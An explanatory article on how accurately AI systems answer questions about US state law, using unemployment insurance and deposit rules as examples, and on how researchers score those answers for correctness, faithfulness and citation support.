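# How reliable AI systems are at answering questions about US state law, and how their answers are checked

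## What makes state law hard for an AI system to answer questions about?

Each US state has its own laws on wages, rent, schools, crime, marriage and unemployment benefits, and collects its current statutes in a code organized by subject. An ordinary legal question can therefore have fifty different answers. Lawyers have long made statutory surveys, which compare how multiple states, often all fifty, treat a single point. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, cite an estimate that one careful survey takes three months. They also describe a team of about six lawyers at the US Department of Labor who spend roughly six months updating a comparison of state unemployment insurance laws.

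Many people now ask AI systems about state law. These systems are built on a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes by predicting what comes next, a small piece at a time. When a user asks about a Utah statute and supplies no legal text, the model answers from its training alone. The answer may be right, but it isn't based on a specific document that the user can open. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first searches a collection of legal texts, and the model then writes its answer from the passages that the search returns. An AI summary shortens a text that somebody has already chosen, such as a bill or a section of the code. In all these cases, the model may copy the law's wording or paraphrase it.

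Lawyers mostly use these tools through research platforms such as Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, whose owners advertise AI surveys of all fifty states. Agencies have tried using them to clean up the law. Hariri and Ho report that Ohio claims to have cut five million words, a third of its code, with the help of an AI tool that the consulting firm Deloitte sells. People without a lawyer tend to ask a general chatbot, using everyday words that may not appear in the statute.

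### How a state code is built

The basic unit of a code is the section, usually a few paragraphs long. Sections are grouped into chapters and chapters into titles, though the names of the levels vary. Section 1-1-1 of the Alabama code, for instance, is the first section of chapter 1 of title 1, and it defines certain words for the rest of the code. A pinpoint citation gives the exact section and subsection said to support a statement.

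States can use quite different names for the same subject. Kansas covers unemployment insurance in its "Employment Security Act", while Florida calls it "Reemployment Assistance". Hariri and Ho had to work out by hand which parts of each state's code dealt with unemployment insurance before they could test any AI system on it.

Even in the right section, a word may not have its ordinary meaning, because codes define their own terms, often in a separate section that governs a whole chapter. For example, the federal unemployment tax statute generally counts a business as an "employer" if it pays $1,500 in wages in a quarter or has at least one worker on 20 days in 20 different weeks of a year. According to the Labor Department's comparison, Alaska's definition covers anyone who employs a worker at any time, and California's covers any business with a payroll over $100. A model that applies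 the ordinary meaning, or another state's, will be wrong about some employers.

Sections also depend on one another. Section R994-403-110c of the Utah Administrative Code, a regulation on unemployment claims, mentions a single exception to the duty to be able to work and to seek full-time work, but the terms of that exception are in paragraph (6) of another section. Someone who has only the first section cannot tell who qualifies for the exception.

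Exceptions are also easy to read too broadly. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Utah section on overpaid benefits that bars the state from recovering attorney fees and costs if its own administrative error caused the overpayment. The exception covers only those fees and costs, and another subsection still requires the person to repay the benefits regardless of fault, but a quick reader could think the debt is forgiven. People make the same kind of mistake. In the Oregon Employment Appeals Board's *EAB Decision 2026-EAB-0514* (2026), a claimant argued that the statute allowed a medical waiver of the requirement to be able to work. The statute lets the agency's director waive only the requirements to register for work and report to an employment office, and the board held that the medical waiver did not exist.

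It can also be hard to tell which version of a law is in force. A new statute or amendment may take effect long after the vote, and the timing sometimes depends on an event instead of a fixed date. For example, the 2021 edition of the Nevada code printed one version of NRS 612.185 (2021), the section that defines "unemployed", with a heading that kept it in force until an official notified the governor that the agency had enough resources for a change, or until October 4, 2020, whichever came first. To tell whether the text still applied on an earlier day in 2020, a reader had to know whether the notice had gone out. The 2021 edition still included this version, although it had expired by October 4, 2020 at the latest.

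State codes often retain expired rules. Afane and colleagues cite a Vermont subsection on extended unemployment benefits that requires a claimant's total wages to be at least one and a half times the wages from their best quarter. This rule covers only benefit years that began between January 3, 1988 and March 7, 1993. For later years, the next subsection replaces it with a test of 40 times the weekly benefit. Michigan's code likewise retains a formula for benefit years that began before October 1, 2000. A search of the current code will find either expired formula word for word, so an answer can quote and cite the code accurately and still give today's claimant a rule that no longer applies.

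### Law outside the code

Even a perfect reading of a state's code may not answer a question, because much binding law is found elsewhere. The code contains the statutes that the legislature passes. Agencies make binding rules, called regulations, under those statutes, and states publish them separately, usually in an administrative code. Agencies also issue interpretations, such as memos and policy statements, that tell their staff how to apply the rules. Courts settle disputes over what any of these texts mean.

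These layers can conflict. In *Exception to Availability for Full-Time Work Provision* (1995), the Arizona Department of Economic Security acknowledged that its regulation required claimants to be available for full-time work, but told staff that they could no longer refuse benefits on that ground to people whose disability kept them from working full time. Anyone who relied on the regulation alone that year would have wrongly told these claimants that they had to be available for full-time work. In Pennsylvania, the rule came from a court. The state's Superior Court has held that a claimant need only be ready to accept some substantial and suitable work, according to *Nonmonetary Eligibility*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Labor's comparison of state laws as of January 2021.

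Both examples concern part-time work search, which illustrates the difficulty well. Unemployment insurance pays people who have lost a job through no fault of their own. Federal law requires them to be able to work, available for work and actively seeking it in each week that they claim benefits. Afane and colleagues point out that Utah, Oregon and Nevada use sources outside their statutes to settle whether someone looking only for part-time work can collect benefits. Each state does this a little differently.

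Oregon's statute requires claimants to be able to work, available for work and actively seeking work. *Oregon Administrative Rule 471-030-0036* (2025), a regulation from the Oregon Employment Department, gives the details. Claimants must generally be willing to work full time, part time and in temporary jobs. But a person whose permanent or long-term impairment prevents full-time work is not "unavailable" for that reason alone if they remain available for some work. The Oregon Employment Appeals Board quoted this exception in a 2026 decision as part of the meaning of the statute's phrase.

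Section 612.375 of the Nevada Revised Statutes (NRS) likewise makes eligibility depend on whether the person "is able to work, and is available for work", and NRS 612.185 requires the agency's administrator to adopt regulations that distinguish between total, partial and part-time unemployment. According to the Labor Department, Nevada's treatment of people with a history of part-time work comes from a regulation, and its treatment of people with medical restrictions comes from an interpretation. Both are hard to find. The contents list of Chapter 612 of the Nevada Administrative Code, which holds the unemployment regulations, has no heading about part-time work search.

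Utah is stricter. The Utah Department of Workforce Services published a regulation in *File No. 35448* (2011) under which a claimant "must be available for full-time work". According to the Labor Department, the state's allowance for medical restrictions also comes from regulation. Judges use these rules too. In the case of a man who had drawn unemployment benefits while applying for federal disability benefits, the Utah Court of Appeals (2014) set out the department's rule that claimants must have no health limitation that would prevent them from immediately accepting full-time work.

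An AI system that searches only the three state codes will find the phrase "available for work" for Oregon and Nevada, and little or nothing about hours. If it then answers "no provision on part-time search," it will describe the code fairly but get the law wrong. Afane and colleagues encountered this problem when they ran a research tool over statutes alone and scored it against the Labor Department's comparison, which also covers regulations and interpretations. The tool missed 69 provisions, 24 of them on just two questions, one of which was about part-time work search. This was partly because a keyword filter removed relevant sections too early. For states like these three, though, better reasoning would not have found the rule, because it was not in the material the tool searched.

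A yes-or-no question can also be too simple for a state's rule. One table in *Nonmonetary Eligibility* lists Utah among the states that allow some people to seek only part-time work, on medical grounds. The next table marks states where part-time work search is acceptable, including Oregon and Nevada but not Utah. Each table makes sense on its own terms, but a tester who turns them into yes-or-no questions will get "yes" for Utah from the first and "no" from the second.

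These three states are not unusual. NELP, a group that campaigns for workers' rights, counts 21 states in its *Unemployment Insurance Policy Advocate's Toolkit* that required full-time availability, through a mix of statutes, regulations and court decisions. In 2002, when it looked for an explicit requirement in the states' unemployment insurance laws, it found one in only eight states.

Statutes and regulations also change at different times. A 2025 Oregon act, Senate Bill 916, made workers on strike eligible for up to ten weeks of unemployment benefits, and the Oregon Employment Department (2025) then had to amend its work search regulation to match. The department had proposed a broader rewrite of the same regulation that October, which moved the exception for people with impairments from paragraph (3)(e) to a new section (4) and was not intended to change who qualifies. If the state adopts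 such a draft, an answer that cites the old paragraph will have an outdated citation even if it describes the exception correctly.

### The size of the material, and who publishes it

The fullest picture of how much text state law contains comes from StateCodes, Hariri and Ho's structured collection of state law as it stood in 2023. It holds the codes of all fifty states, with 1.8 million statutory sections and 488 million words, and regulations from 45 states, with 2.2 million sections and 268 million words. Measured in characters, the statutes alone are about 60 times as long as the US Code, which collects the federal government's general statutes.

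Sections of state law vary widely in length. A statutory section averages 265 words, but the longest runs to 332,000, and one section of regulations reaches 609,000. The number of sections also varies, from about 4,700 statutory sections in the corpus for Illinois to nearly 160,000 for California. This gap probably has as much to do with how the text is divided as with how much law each state has. A system that searches section by section may therefore retrieve a single sentence in one state and the equivalent of a small book in another.

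Hariri and Ho took the text from Justia, a private legal publisher, because the states publish their codes online in formats that have little in common, and sometimes even a single state's statutes and regulations are in different formats. Guha and Zambrano describe the same obstacle for legal scholars in *The State Statutes Project*. No single open database holds all state laws in a form that people can navigate, and where a state does publish its code, researchers may have to search PDF documents by keyword without knowing what words the legislature used. Statutes and regulations are free of copyright, but contracts can still restrict sharing. Guha and Zambrano had access to decades of state codes but could not share them because of the terms on which they had obtained them.

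Each state designates an official version of its code as authoritative, and a court follows that version if a private publisher's copy differs. Most private copies are accurate most of the time, but they can lag. One example involves two private sites' copies of Oregon's regulation on work search, Section 471-030-0036 of the Oregon Administrative Rules. Justia's copy, current through September 1, 2024, has the same wording in paragraph (1)(a) as the text that the agency gave as current in October 2025. Public.Law's copy, with an access date of May 26, 2025, has different wording in that paragraph. Its paragraph (3)(f)(A) also differs from the agency's text. It makes people unavailable for work if they miss a suitable job because of illness, injury or other incapacity, while the agency's text covers a job missed for any reason. Public.Law's page apparently held the older rule despite its later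 date, and an AI system that drew on it would repeat the discrepancy.

### How researchers score the answers

Most tests of AI systems on state law use yes-or-no questions because software can check the replies against an answer key, the set of answers that the testers treat as true. Four measures recur in the results, and a small invented example can explain them.

Suppose a tester asks, for each of ten states, whether a claimant may look only for part-time work. The answer key has "yes" for four states and "no" for six. The system answers "yes" for five states and is right about three of them. It answers "no" for the other five and is right about four, missing one state where the key has "yes".

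Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here seven out of ten, or 0.70. Precision is the share of the "yes" answers that are right: three out of five, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the true "yes" states that the system found: three out of four, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies nearer to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

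A system with low precision gives many false "yes" answers, which lawyers lose time checking. Low recall leads to false "no" answers, which may never be noticed because there is no citation to check, and a claimant may believe one and not apply.

Now compare the system with two that have read no law at all, one that answers "yes" for every state and one that always answers "no":

| Answers in the invented test | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
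|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system above | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| "Yes" for all ten states | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| "No" for all ten states | 0.60 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A system that answers "yes" for every state gets perfect recall because it misses no true "yes", but the user learns nothing about any state. Answering "no" every time still gives fairly high accuracy, since most of the ten states are "no". These figures therefore mean little until the reader knows how many of the true answers were "yes".

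Afane and colleagues ran the same check on their questions about unemployment insurance. According to their results table, a system that answered "yes" to every question would have a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.67. The paper's introduction gives the F1 as 73 percent, but half of the correct answers are "yes", so the formula gives 0.67.

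## When is an answer about a statute correct, and when only faithful to its source?

To measure accuracy, precision or recall, someone must first decide which answers are right. For an answer about a statute, that means checking whether it is true of current law, whether the cited text supports it, whether that text governs the question, and whether the answer omits anything that would change the outcome. An answer can pass any one of these tests and fail another.

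In an invented state, Section 10 of the code gives landlords 30 days to return the deposit on an apartment, or 60 days if they are repairing damage. Until last year, the 30-day limit was 20 days. Section 12 covers interest on deposits, and Section 40 sets the same 30- and 60-day limits for shops. A tenant asks how long the landlord of her apartment has to return her deposit.

| Answer | Text cited | A test it passes | A test it fails |
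|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, or 60 for repairs | Section 12, on interest | True of current law | Cited text supports it |
| 20 days, or 60 for repairs | Last year's Section 10 | Cited text supports it | True of current law |
| 30 days | Current Section 10 | Cited text governs the question | Nothing important left out |
| 30 days, or 60 for repairs | Section 40, on shops | Nothing important left out | Cited text governs the question |

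An answer is correct if it accurately states the law in force that governs the question. It is faithful if the supplied or cited source supports it, whether or not that source settles the question. The answer "20 days" is faithful to last year's Section 10 but wrong today, like an answer that quotes Vermont's expired formula for extended benefits. The answer that cites Section 12 is correct but not faithful, because that section contains no deadline for a tenant to show her landlord. The answer "30 days" with no qualification could lead her to go to court a month too early if the landlord is repairing damage.

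Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) report in *Hallucination-Free?* that the research tool Lexis+ AI described a Missouri statute that made unauthorized camping on state land a misdemeanor, and cited a Missouri Supreme Court decision. The court discussed the statute in that decision but struck it down, which the answer failed to mention.

### Scoring the answer and the citation separately

Researchers often call faithfulness "groundedness", but their definitions vary. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of retrieval-augmented generation on Canadian case law, defines groundedness as the share of an answer's individual claims that the supplied documents support, and states that it does not measure legal correctness. If the search step returned an overruled decision, an answer that repeated it accurately would be scored as fully grounded.

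Magesh and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which an answer is grounded only if its key statements cite valid law that applies to the question. An answer that accurately reports a document from the wrong state is "misgrounded".

They put 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools and to GPT-4 in the spring of 2024, and graded the responses by hand in two steps. The first step was correctness. A response is correct if it is true and relevant, and incorrect if it contains any false information. It is a refusal if the tool declines to answer or replies with something irrelevant. The second step, groundedness, applies only to correct responses. These are grounded if the citations hold up, misgrounded if a cited source doesn't support the statement or doesn't apply, and ungrounded if key statements have no citation. The two scores combine into three results:

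| Result | Responses it covers |
|---|---|
| Accurate | Correct and grounded |
| Hallucinated | Incorrect, or correct but misgrounded |
| Incomplete | Refusals, and responses that are correct but ungrounded |

Their example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that recognized the right, is accurate. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning, counts as hallucinated even though the answer is true, because it misstates what the source says. "Yes" with no citation is incomplete.

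Vendors have used narrower definitions of hallucination. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to mean only invented cases, statutes or regulations. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would never hallucinate.

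Magesh and colleagues' own scheme counts a partial answer as correct if nothing in it is false, so the bare "30 days" in the invented example would pass as accurate. A single false detail makes the whole response incorrect, which gives long answers more chances to fail. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and the researchers give this as one reason for Westlaw's higher hallucination rate. The scheme leaves the citations of incorrect responses unscored, so its results don't show how often a tool finds the right law and then misreads it.

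Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, scored each response on both its answer and its citation. The test used 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar examination, each with a known governing article, and four models, most of them small or a few years old. The models had to explain their reasoning but were not asked for citations. On the criminal-law questions, between 24% and 42% of each model's responses gave the right answer without citing the governing article. Another 15% to 22% cited the governing article but got the answer wrong.

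These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary legal questions. Responses counted as misses if they had no citation or cited a different but relevant article. Multiple-choice questions also let a model reach the right option by elimination. A follow-up on the civil-law questions gives stronger evidence of the problem. Liao told the models that they could leave out an article number if they were unsure of it. For three of the four models, the share of responses citing an article fell from between 71% and 90% to about 5%, yet accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The experiment can't show how the models reached their answers, but it gives readers little reason to assume that an answer is based on the article it cites.

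The same mismatches occur in US state law. Hariri and Ho checked by hand 30 answers about unemployment insurance from models released in 2024 that had searched the law first. The models cited the right section 73% of the time. Only 79% of the answers citing the right section were correct, and some correct answers cited the wrong one. Thirty answers are too few to estimate either rate precisely, but they show that both kinds of error occur.

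### A deposit, and a subsection that moved

Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, graded general models that answered from memory. They turned 100 requests for help on Reddit into short scenarios about housing, work, family, crime and traffic, and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in their versions of late 2024, had to answer the question, give a pinpoint citation and summarize the law found there. Each model answered ten times, and the researchers kept its most frequent response. Two lawyers then looked up the cited provisions and chose one of four labels:

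- **Accurate:** the summary matches the cited law in all essential respects.
- **Minor hallucination:** it matches in most essential respects, but the citation is slightly off, for instance, or the summary adds a likely but unsupported detail.
- **Major hallucination:** the summary is worse than that.
- **No law:** the model replied that no written law applied.

The hallucination rate is then:

Rate = (minor + major) ÷ (minor + major + accurate + no law)

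The lawyers compared each summary with the provision the model had cited, so the labels mostly measure faithfulness. They also checked that the answer addressed the question and that the summary supported it, but they did not grade the answer itself. Only 22 of 900 responses failed either check. A response could pass both checks and still overlook another provision that changed the result.

In one of their examples, a Los Angeles tenant has waited 45 days for a security deposit. The model's answer was that the landlord had 21 days to return it, with a citation to section 1950.5(g)(1) of the California Civil Code. The lawyers confirmed the 21-day rule but found it in subdivision (h)(1), so they recorded the error as a minor hallucination.

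The subsection the model cited was apparently correct when it answered but out of date by the time the lawyers checked it. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023) reproduces the act that rewrote section 1950.5 from July 1, 2024, and in that version the 21-day rule is at (g)(1). A further amendment, effective January 1, 2025, inserted a new subdivision (g), which requires landlords to photograph apartments, and so moved the 21-day rule to (h)(1). Curran and colleagues tested the models in late 2024 but printed the later wording as the actual law.

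Anyone checking the citation now could easily make a similar mistake. Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) contains the text that took effect in January 2025, despite the year in its title. A copy on the Santa Clara County Superior Court's website has the deadline at (g)(1). The legislature has since changed the rules on returning deposits again. According to the California Department of Real Estate's *Real Estate-Related 2025 End-of-Year Chaptered Bill Summaries*, landlords who receive a deposit electronically must now generally return it the same way.

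The example also shows that an accurate summary can omit something the user needs. Under subdivision (h)(3), a landlord who cannot reasonably finish repairs within 21 days may deduct a good-faith estimate of the cost, and must send the final figures within 14 days of completing the work. A landlord could therefore lawfully still hold part of the deposit on day 45, if the tenant received the estimate by day 21. The model's answer included the itemized statement of deductions but not this exception. The lawyers' only stated objection was to the subsection number.

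### How the denominator changes a ranking

The error-rate formula in *Place Matters* counts "no law" replies in the total but never as errors, so a model can lower its error rate by giving more of them. Gemini gave far more of these replies than the other two models. For Los Angeles, it had 14 minor errors, 34 major errors, 27 accurate summaries and 25 "no law" replies. Its 48 errors are 48% of all 100 replies, but 64% of the 75 replies that named a law. The table repeats the calculation for the other two models and for London.

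| Place and model | Accurate | Minor | Major | No law | Error rate, all replies | Error rate without "no law" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, GPT-4o | 56 | 30 | 13 | 1 | 43% | 43% |
| Los Angeles, Claude | 55 | 20 | 25 | 0 | 45% | 45% |
| Los Angeles, Gemini | 27 | 14 | 34 | 25 | 48% | 64% |
| London, GPT-4o | 38 | 18 | 40 | 4 | 58% | 60% |
| London, Claude | 42 | 21 | 36 | 1 | 57% | 58% |
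| London, Gemini | 25 | 13 | 36 | 26 | 49% | 66% |

In Los Angeles the models stay in the same order, but the gap between Gemini and Claude grows from 3 percentage points to 19. In London Gemini goes from best to worst. Across all three cities it drops from second place, at 53%, to last, at 71%.

The fairer rate depends on whether the "no law" replies were right, but the label records only what the model replied. Claude named a law for every Los Angeles scenario, which suggests that Gemini missed some, although naming a law doesn't prove that it applies. Gemini's error rate for Los Angeles was 48% if all 25 of its "no law" replies were right, and 73% if all were wrong. Magesh and colleagues handle the same problem by reporting two hallucination rates, one for all responses and one for those that gave a direct answer.

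Whether minor errors are counted matters at least as much. GPT-4o's error rate for Los Angeles falls from 43% to 13% if only major errors count. The lower figure may suit a tenant who just wants to know the deadline, but a lawyer who has to cite the subsection in a court filing needs the higher one.

### When lawyers disagree about the label

All of these rates rest on human judgment, so researchers usually have two people label some of the same items and report how often they agree. Raw agreement can flatter them, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

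Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two people trained in French law judged whether court decisions had applied an article without citing it. They gave the same yes-or-no label in 66.6% of 1,015 cases. Chance alone would produce agreement of about 50%, so kappa is (0.666 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or about 0.33.

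Curran and colleagues report a kappa of 0.66 for the 201 responses that both lawyers labeled, excluding "no law" replies. A kappa above 0.60 is conventionally called "substantial" agreement, but given how often the study used each label, 0.66 implies that the two lawyers disagreed on roughly one response in five. Magesh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77, with raw agreement of 85.4%, on a sample of 48 responses. Their extra grader worked only from the written instructions and never saw the first labels, which makes the result more convincing despite the small sample.

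High agreement between reviewers does not guarantee a correct label. If two lawyers both checked a citation against the 2025 version of the California deposit statute, they would both mark it as wrong even though it had been correct in 2024.

Annotators can disagree even when they work carefully. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) found that there were good arguments for either label in most disagreements between its annotators, and that clear mistakes were rare. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* connects the French results to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between the "core" of a legal concept, where its application is clear, and its "penumbra", where it is uncertain. For example, someone who will take any full-time job is plainly "available for work", but the status of someone who can manage only 25 hours a week may be unclear until a regulation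 or a court settles it.

Both studies had another legally trained person decide the disputed cases. This gives software a single label to score against, but the label no longer shows that the question was close. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) questions how far law has a fixed "ground truth", since the outcome of a dispute can depend on procedure and a higher court can reverse it. That doubt is reasonable for an unsettled phrase in a new statute, but not for a 21-day deadline, which anyone can look up. When a phrase is unsettled, the best answer would explain both readings, and a test that accepts only one of them would penalize it.

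### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

LaborBench, a set of questions that Hariri and Ho built from the Labor Department's comparison of unemployment laws, loses detail when it reduces those laws to yes-or-no answers. One of the department's tables lists states whose definition of "employer" differs from the federal one. Alaska's rule has no payroll threshold and California's has one, but the yes-or-no version records both as "yes". The researchers also moved any footnotes in the tables out of the answers and into a separate field.

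The models explained their reasoning before giving a final true or false answer, and the main scores counted only that answer. A model would get full marks for answering "yes" for Alaska even if it then invented a payroll threshold, and no marks if it described Alaska's rule perfectly but wrongly said the federal rule was the same.

Some questions are also too imprecise to have a single answer. Afane and colleagues tested their own research tool, STARA, on the same benchmark and classed 44 of its answers as reasoning errors. Many of these involved expired rules that were still in the code, and the questions did not specify whether such rules should count. The employer question is similarly imprecise. A state can use the federal thresholds for wages and weeks but have different exemptions for farm or domestic workers, and whether its definition then "differs" depends on why the person is asking.

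Exceptions also cause problems. Afane and colleagues treat Colorado as a state that accepts a part-time work search because of a provision for people with a documented physical or mental impairment. That "yes" is defensible in a national survey, but it could be wrong for a healthy parent who wants to work mornings.

They recommend that questions state the period they cover, whether expired provisions count and how to treat exceptions. They also suggest grading the reasoning as well as the result. For example, "Does Colorado accept part-time work search?" might become "In March 2026, could a Colorado claimant with no medical restriction collect benefits while looking only for part-time work, and which provision determines the answer?"

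## What changes when a system restates the law instead of quoting it?

An AI system can answer a question about state law by quoting the statute, or by restating or combining its text in new words. Researchers call the first kind of answer extractive and the second abstractive. Most AI answers fall between the two. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) defines five "operating points" along this range.

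The table applies them to the invented state from the previous section. Suppose its Section 10 reads, "A landlord shall return the deposit within 30 days, or within 60 days if the landlord is repairing damage." A tenant whose apartment needs no repairs asks how long her landlord has to return the deposit.

| Operating point | What the system may do | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Show passages from the source | The full text of Section 10 |
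| Quoted | Join exact quotations with a few words of its own | The landlord must return it "within 30 days, or within 60 days if the landlord is repairing damage." |
| Paraphrased | Reword the source but keep all its information | Your landlord has 30 days to give the deposit back, or 60 days while fixing damage. |
| Entailed | Leave things out and draw conclusions, but add nothing | Your landlord has 30 days, because there is nothing to repair. |
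| Abstractive | Add claims that the cited source does not support | Your landlord has 30 days, and owes you double if he is late. |

A paraphrased answer and the text it cites imply each other. An entailed answer follows from the cited text but doesn't imply it, so nobody could work out the 60-day rule from the entailed answer in the table. The claim about double payment may be true, but the tenant would need another source to confirm it.

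### What rewording costs a reader who checks

Worledge and colleagues compared seven systems on 480 questions, none chosen to test knowledge of law. The questions were ordinary Google searches, similar searches that also asked for the answer to be explained to a third grader, puzzles that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, and requests for medical advice.

Five of the systems matched the five operating points. GPT-4 wrote a quoted answer from passages the researchers supplied, then rewrote it as a paraphrased, an entailed and an abstractive answer, so all four versions started from the same evidence. In the sixth system, GPT-4 answered from memory and a Google tool looked for supporting sources afterwards. The seventh was Google's Gemini app in August and September 2024, which also found some of its citations after writing its answer.

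Thirty-one crowd workers rated how useful each answer seemed on a scale from 1 to 3. They also judged whether the citations in each sentence supported every claim in that sentence, and the researchers timed this check.

The answers seemed more useful the less text they copied. The paper reports a gain of up to 200%, which is the most that a scale from 1 to 3 allows, so the researchers may have rescaled the ratings first. Just rewording the quotations added more than 40% to the time a worker needed to verify a sentence, and some of the most abstractive answers took three times as long to check as quoted ones. The next table gives the share of sentences that lacked full support, calculated from the paper's counts.

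| System | Sentences without full support | Most common reason | Average words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 10% | No citation | 57 |
| Paraphrased | 11% | Citation covers only part of the sentence | 60 |
| Entailed | 15% | Citation covers only part of the sentence | 33 |
| Abstractive | 24% | Citation covers only part of the sentence | 38 |
| GPT-4, sources found afterwards | 57% | No citation | 34 |
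| Gemini app, 2024 | 83% | No citation | 48 |

Going from quoted to entailed answers raised the failure rate by only about five percentage points and made the answers 40% shorter. The two systems that wrote their answers first and then looked for sources did far worse. This suggests that when a system looks for sources matters more than whether it quotes or restates them.

But restating made the failures harder to see. About two-thirds of the failures in quoted answers were sentences with no citation, which a reader notices immediately. In entailed answers, about two-thirds were sentences with a relevant citation that supported only some of the claims. If a sentence gives a deadline and an exception, a lawyer might open the cited subsection, find the deadline and stop reading, without noticing that the exception has no source.

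Systems that depend on supplied passages also decline to answer more often. On 300 questions for which software had to find the sources, they left 44 unanswered, mostly because the search had failed. GPT-4 working from memory left four unanswered. When the researchers supplied passages known to contain the answer, the systems that depend on passages answered every question.

These results are limited because the workers rated how useful an answer seemed, and many could not have known whether it was true. The researchers also generated each quoted answer ten times and kept the version with the fewest unquoted words, which may have made those answers easier to check. Newer models probably cite better than those of 2024, but restated answers may still take longer to check, since a reader has to compare the restatement with the original however good the model is.

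### Is a system more faithful, or does it just copy more?

A developer can raise a system's faithfulness score by making it copy more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, designed a test that separates this effect from real improvement. They used BART, a small language model of the time, for tasks that included writing a headline from the first sentence of a news story.

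Researchers sorted the training examples into four groups by how many of the headline's words also appeared in the story, and trained one model on each group. Raters then judged 200 headlines from each model, with three raters per headline. The model that copied least took 50% of its words from the story, and 72% of the judgments on its headlines were "faithful". For the model that copied most, the figures were 87% and 89%.

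The four models form a trade-off curve that shows how much faithfulness a developer can gain from copying alone. A new method is a real improvement only if it lies above the curve, where it is more faithful than a model that copies just as much. The curve values in the table come from a straight line between the two nearest models.

| System | Words copied | Judged faithful | Curve at that level of copying | Difference in points |
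|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, trained on all examples | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation and DAE were existing methods for making summaries more faithful. The first drops training examples that the model predicts badly, and the second trains only on words that a checking program labels as factual. Both beat the standard model by three points or more, but neither beat the curve, so on this task they showed no benefit beyond what extra copying gives. The selector, the researchers' own method, took the four models' headlines for each story and chose the least copied one that a checking program rated as faithful.

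When the researchers used the human ratings to make that choice, 98% of the judgments were "faithful", and only 64% of the words were copied. A faithful restatement was therefore usually available, and the main difficulty was recognizing it.

Both studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and headlines are much simpler than statutes, but the principle still applies to legal products. If a vendor reports that a new version is more faithful, a buyer should ask whether it also copies more from the source text.

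### How a restatement can change the rule

In Hariri and Ho's test of models released in 2024, Google's Gemini put the threshold for counting a business as an employer at 20 days in Colorado and 20 weeks under federal law. An employer reading this answer would conclude that the federal test was much harder to meet.

The Colorado and federal tests are nearly word for word the same. Both require a worker on 20 days of the year. Colorado's statute adds "each day being in a different calendar week", and the federal statute adds "each being in a different calendar week".

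Either short form could be acceptable on its own. The Labor Department uses "20 weeks" as a label for the federal rule in the title of its comparison table, and the model may have got the phrase from there. The model erred by shortening the same rule in two ways and then treating the results as different rules.

Each short form can also mislead. A shop that hires a helper for 20 days in a row in December employs someone in four calendar weeks at most, so it doesn't meet this test under either law. A bakery that hires a helper every Saturday for 20 weeks does meet it, although its owner might think "20 weeks" means full weeks of work.

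Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) argue in *JUDGEBERT* that preserving meaning in a legal text is a different task from preserving it in ordinary writing. They built a dataset of paired French legal texts and a measure of whether a simplified version keeps the legal meaning. The measure matched human judgments better than existing measures did. It also passed two basic checks that the others failed, giving identical sentences the maximum score and unrelated ones zero.

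*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) grades an answer against the legal text that the model received, on four levels:

- **Fully supported:** the text supports the main conclusion and every other important claim.
- **Partially supported:** it supports the main conclusion but not all the other claims.
- **Unsupported:** it does not support the main conclusion, even if it covers the same topic.
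- **Contradicted:** it conflicts with the answer.

A grader with both employer definitions would mark Gemini's comparison as contradicted. With only Colorado's section, the grader could confirm the 20 days but couldn't judge the claim about federal law. Graders therefore need the text of both laws to check an answer that compares them.

Newer results from court decisions suggest that restating still causes errors. *From Judgments to Issues* (July 2026) describes a language model that listed the authorities cited in 50 decisions and explained how the judge had used each one. Annotators found 80% of the explanations faithful. Software had already filtered the output for invented citations, so most of the remaining errors probably concerned real authorities that the model had described wrongly. Explaining a judge's reasoning is harder than restating a deadline, so the rate for statutes could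 be quite different.

### How an accurate quotation can mislead

Copying the law avoids these changes in wording, but a system may copy a provision that doesn't apply to the question. Afane and colleagues asked their tool, STARA, how states calculate weekly unemployment benefits. It reported a rate of 67% of a person's average after-tax weekly wage for Michigan and a formula based on the person's highest-earning quarter for Indiana.

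Both formulas were in the codes, and both answers included the date limits. Michigan's formula, the expired one mentioned earlier, applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000, and Indiana's applies only to claims filed before July 2012. STARA described the Indiana method as historical. But the test recorded each answer as a plain "yes", as if the state still used the method.

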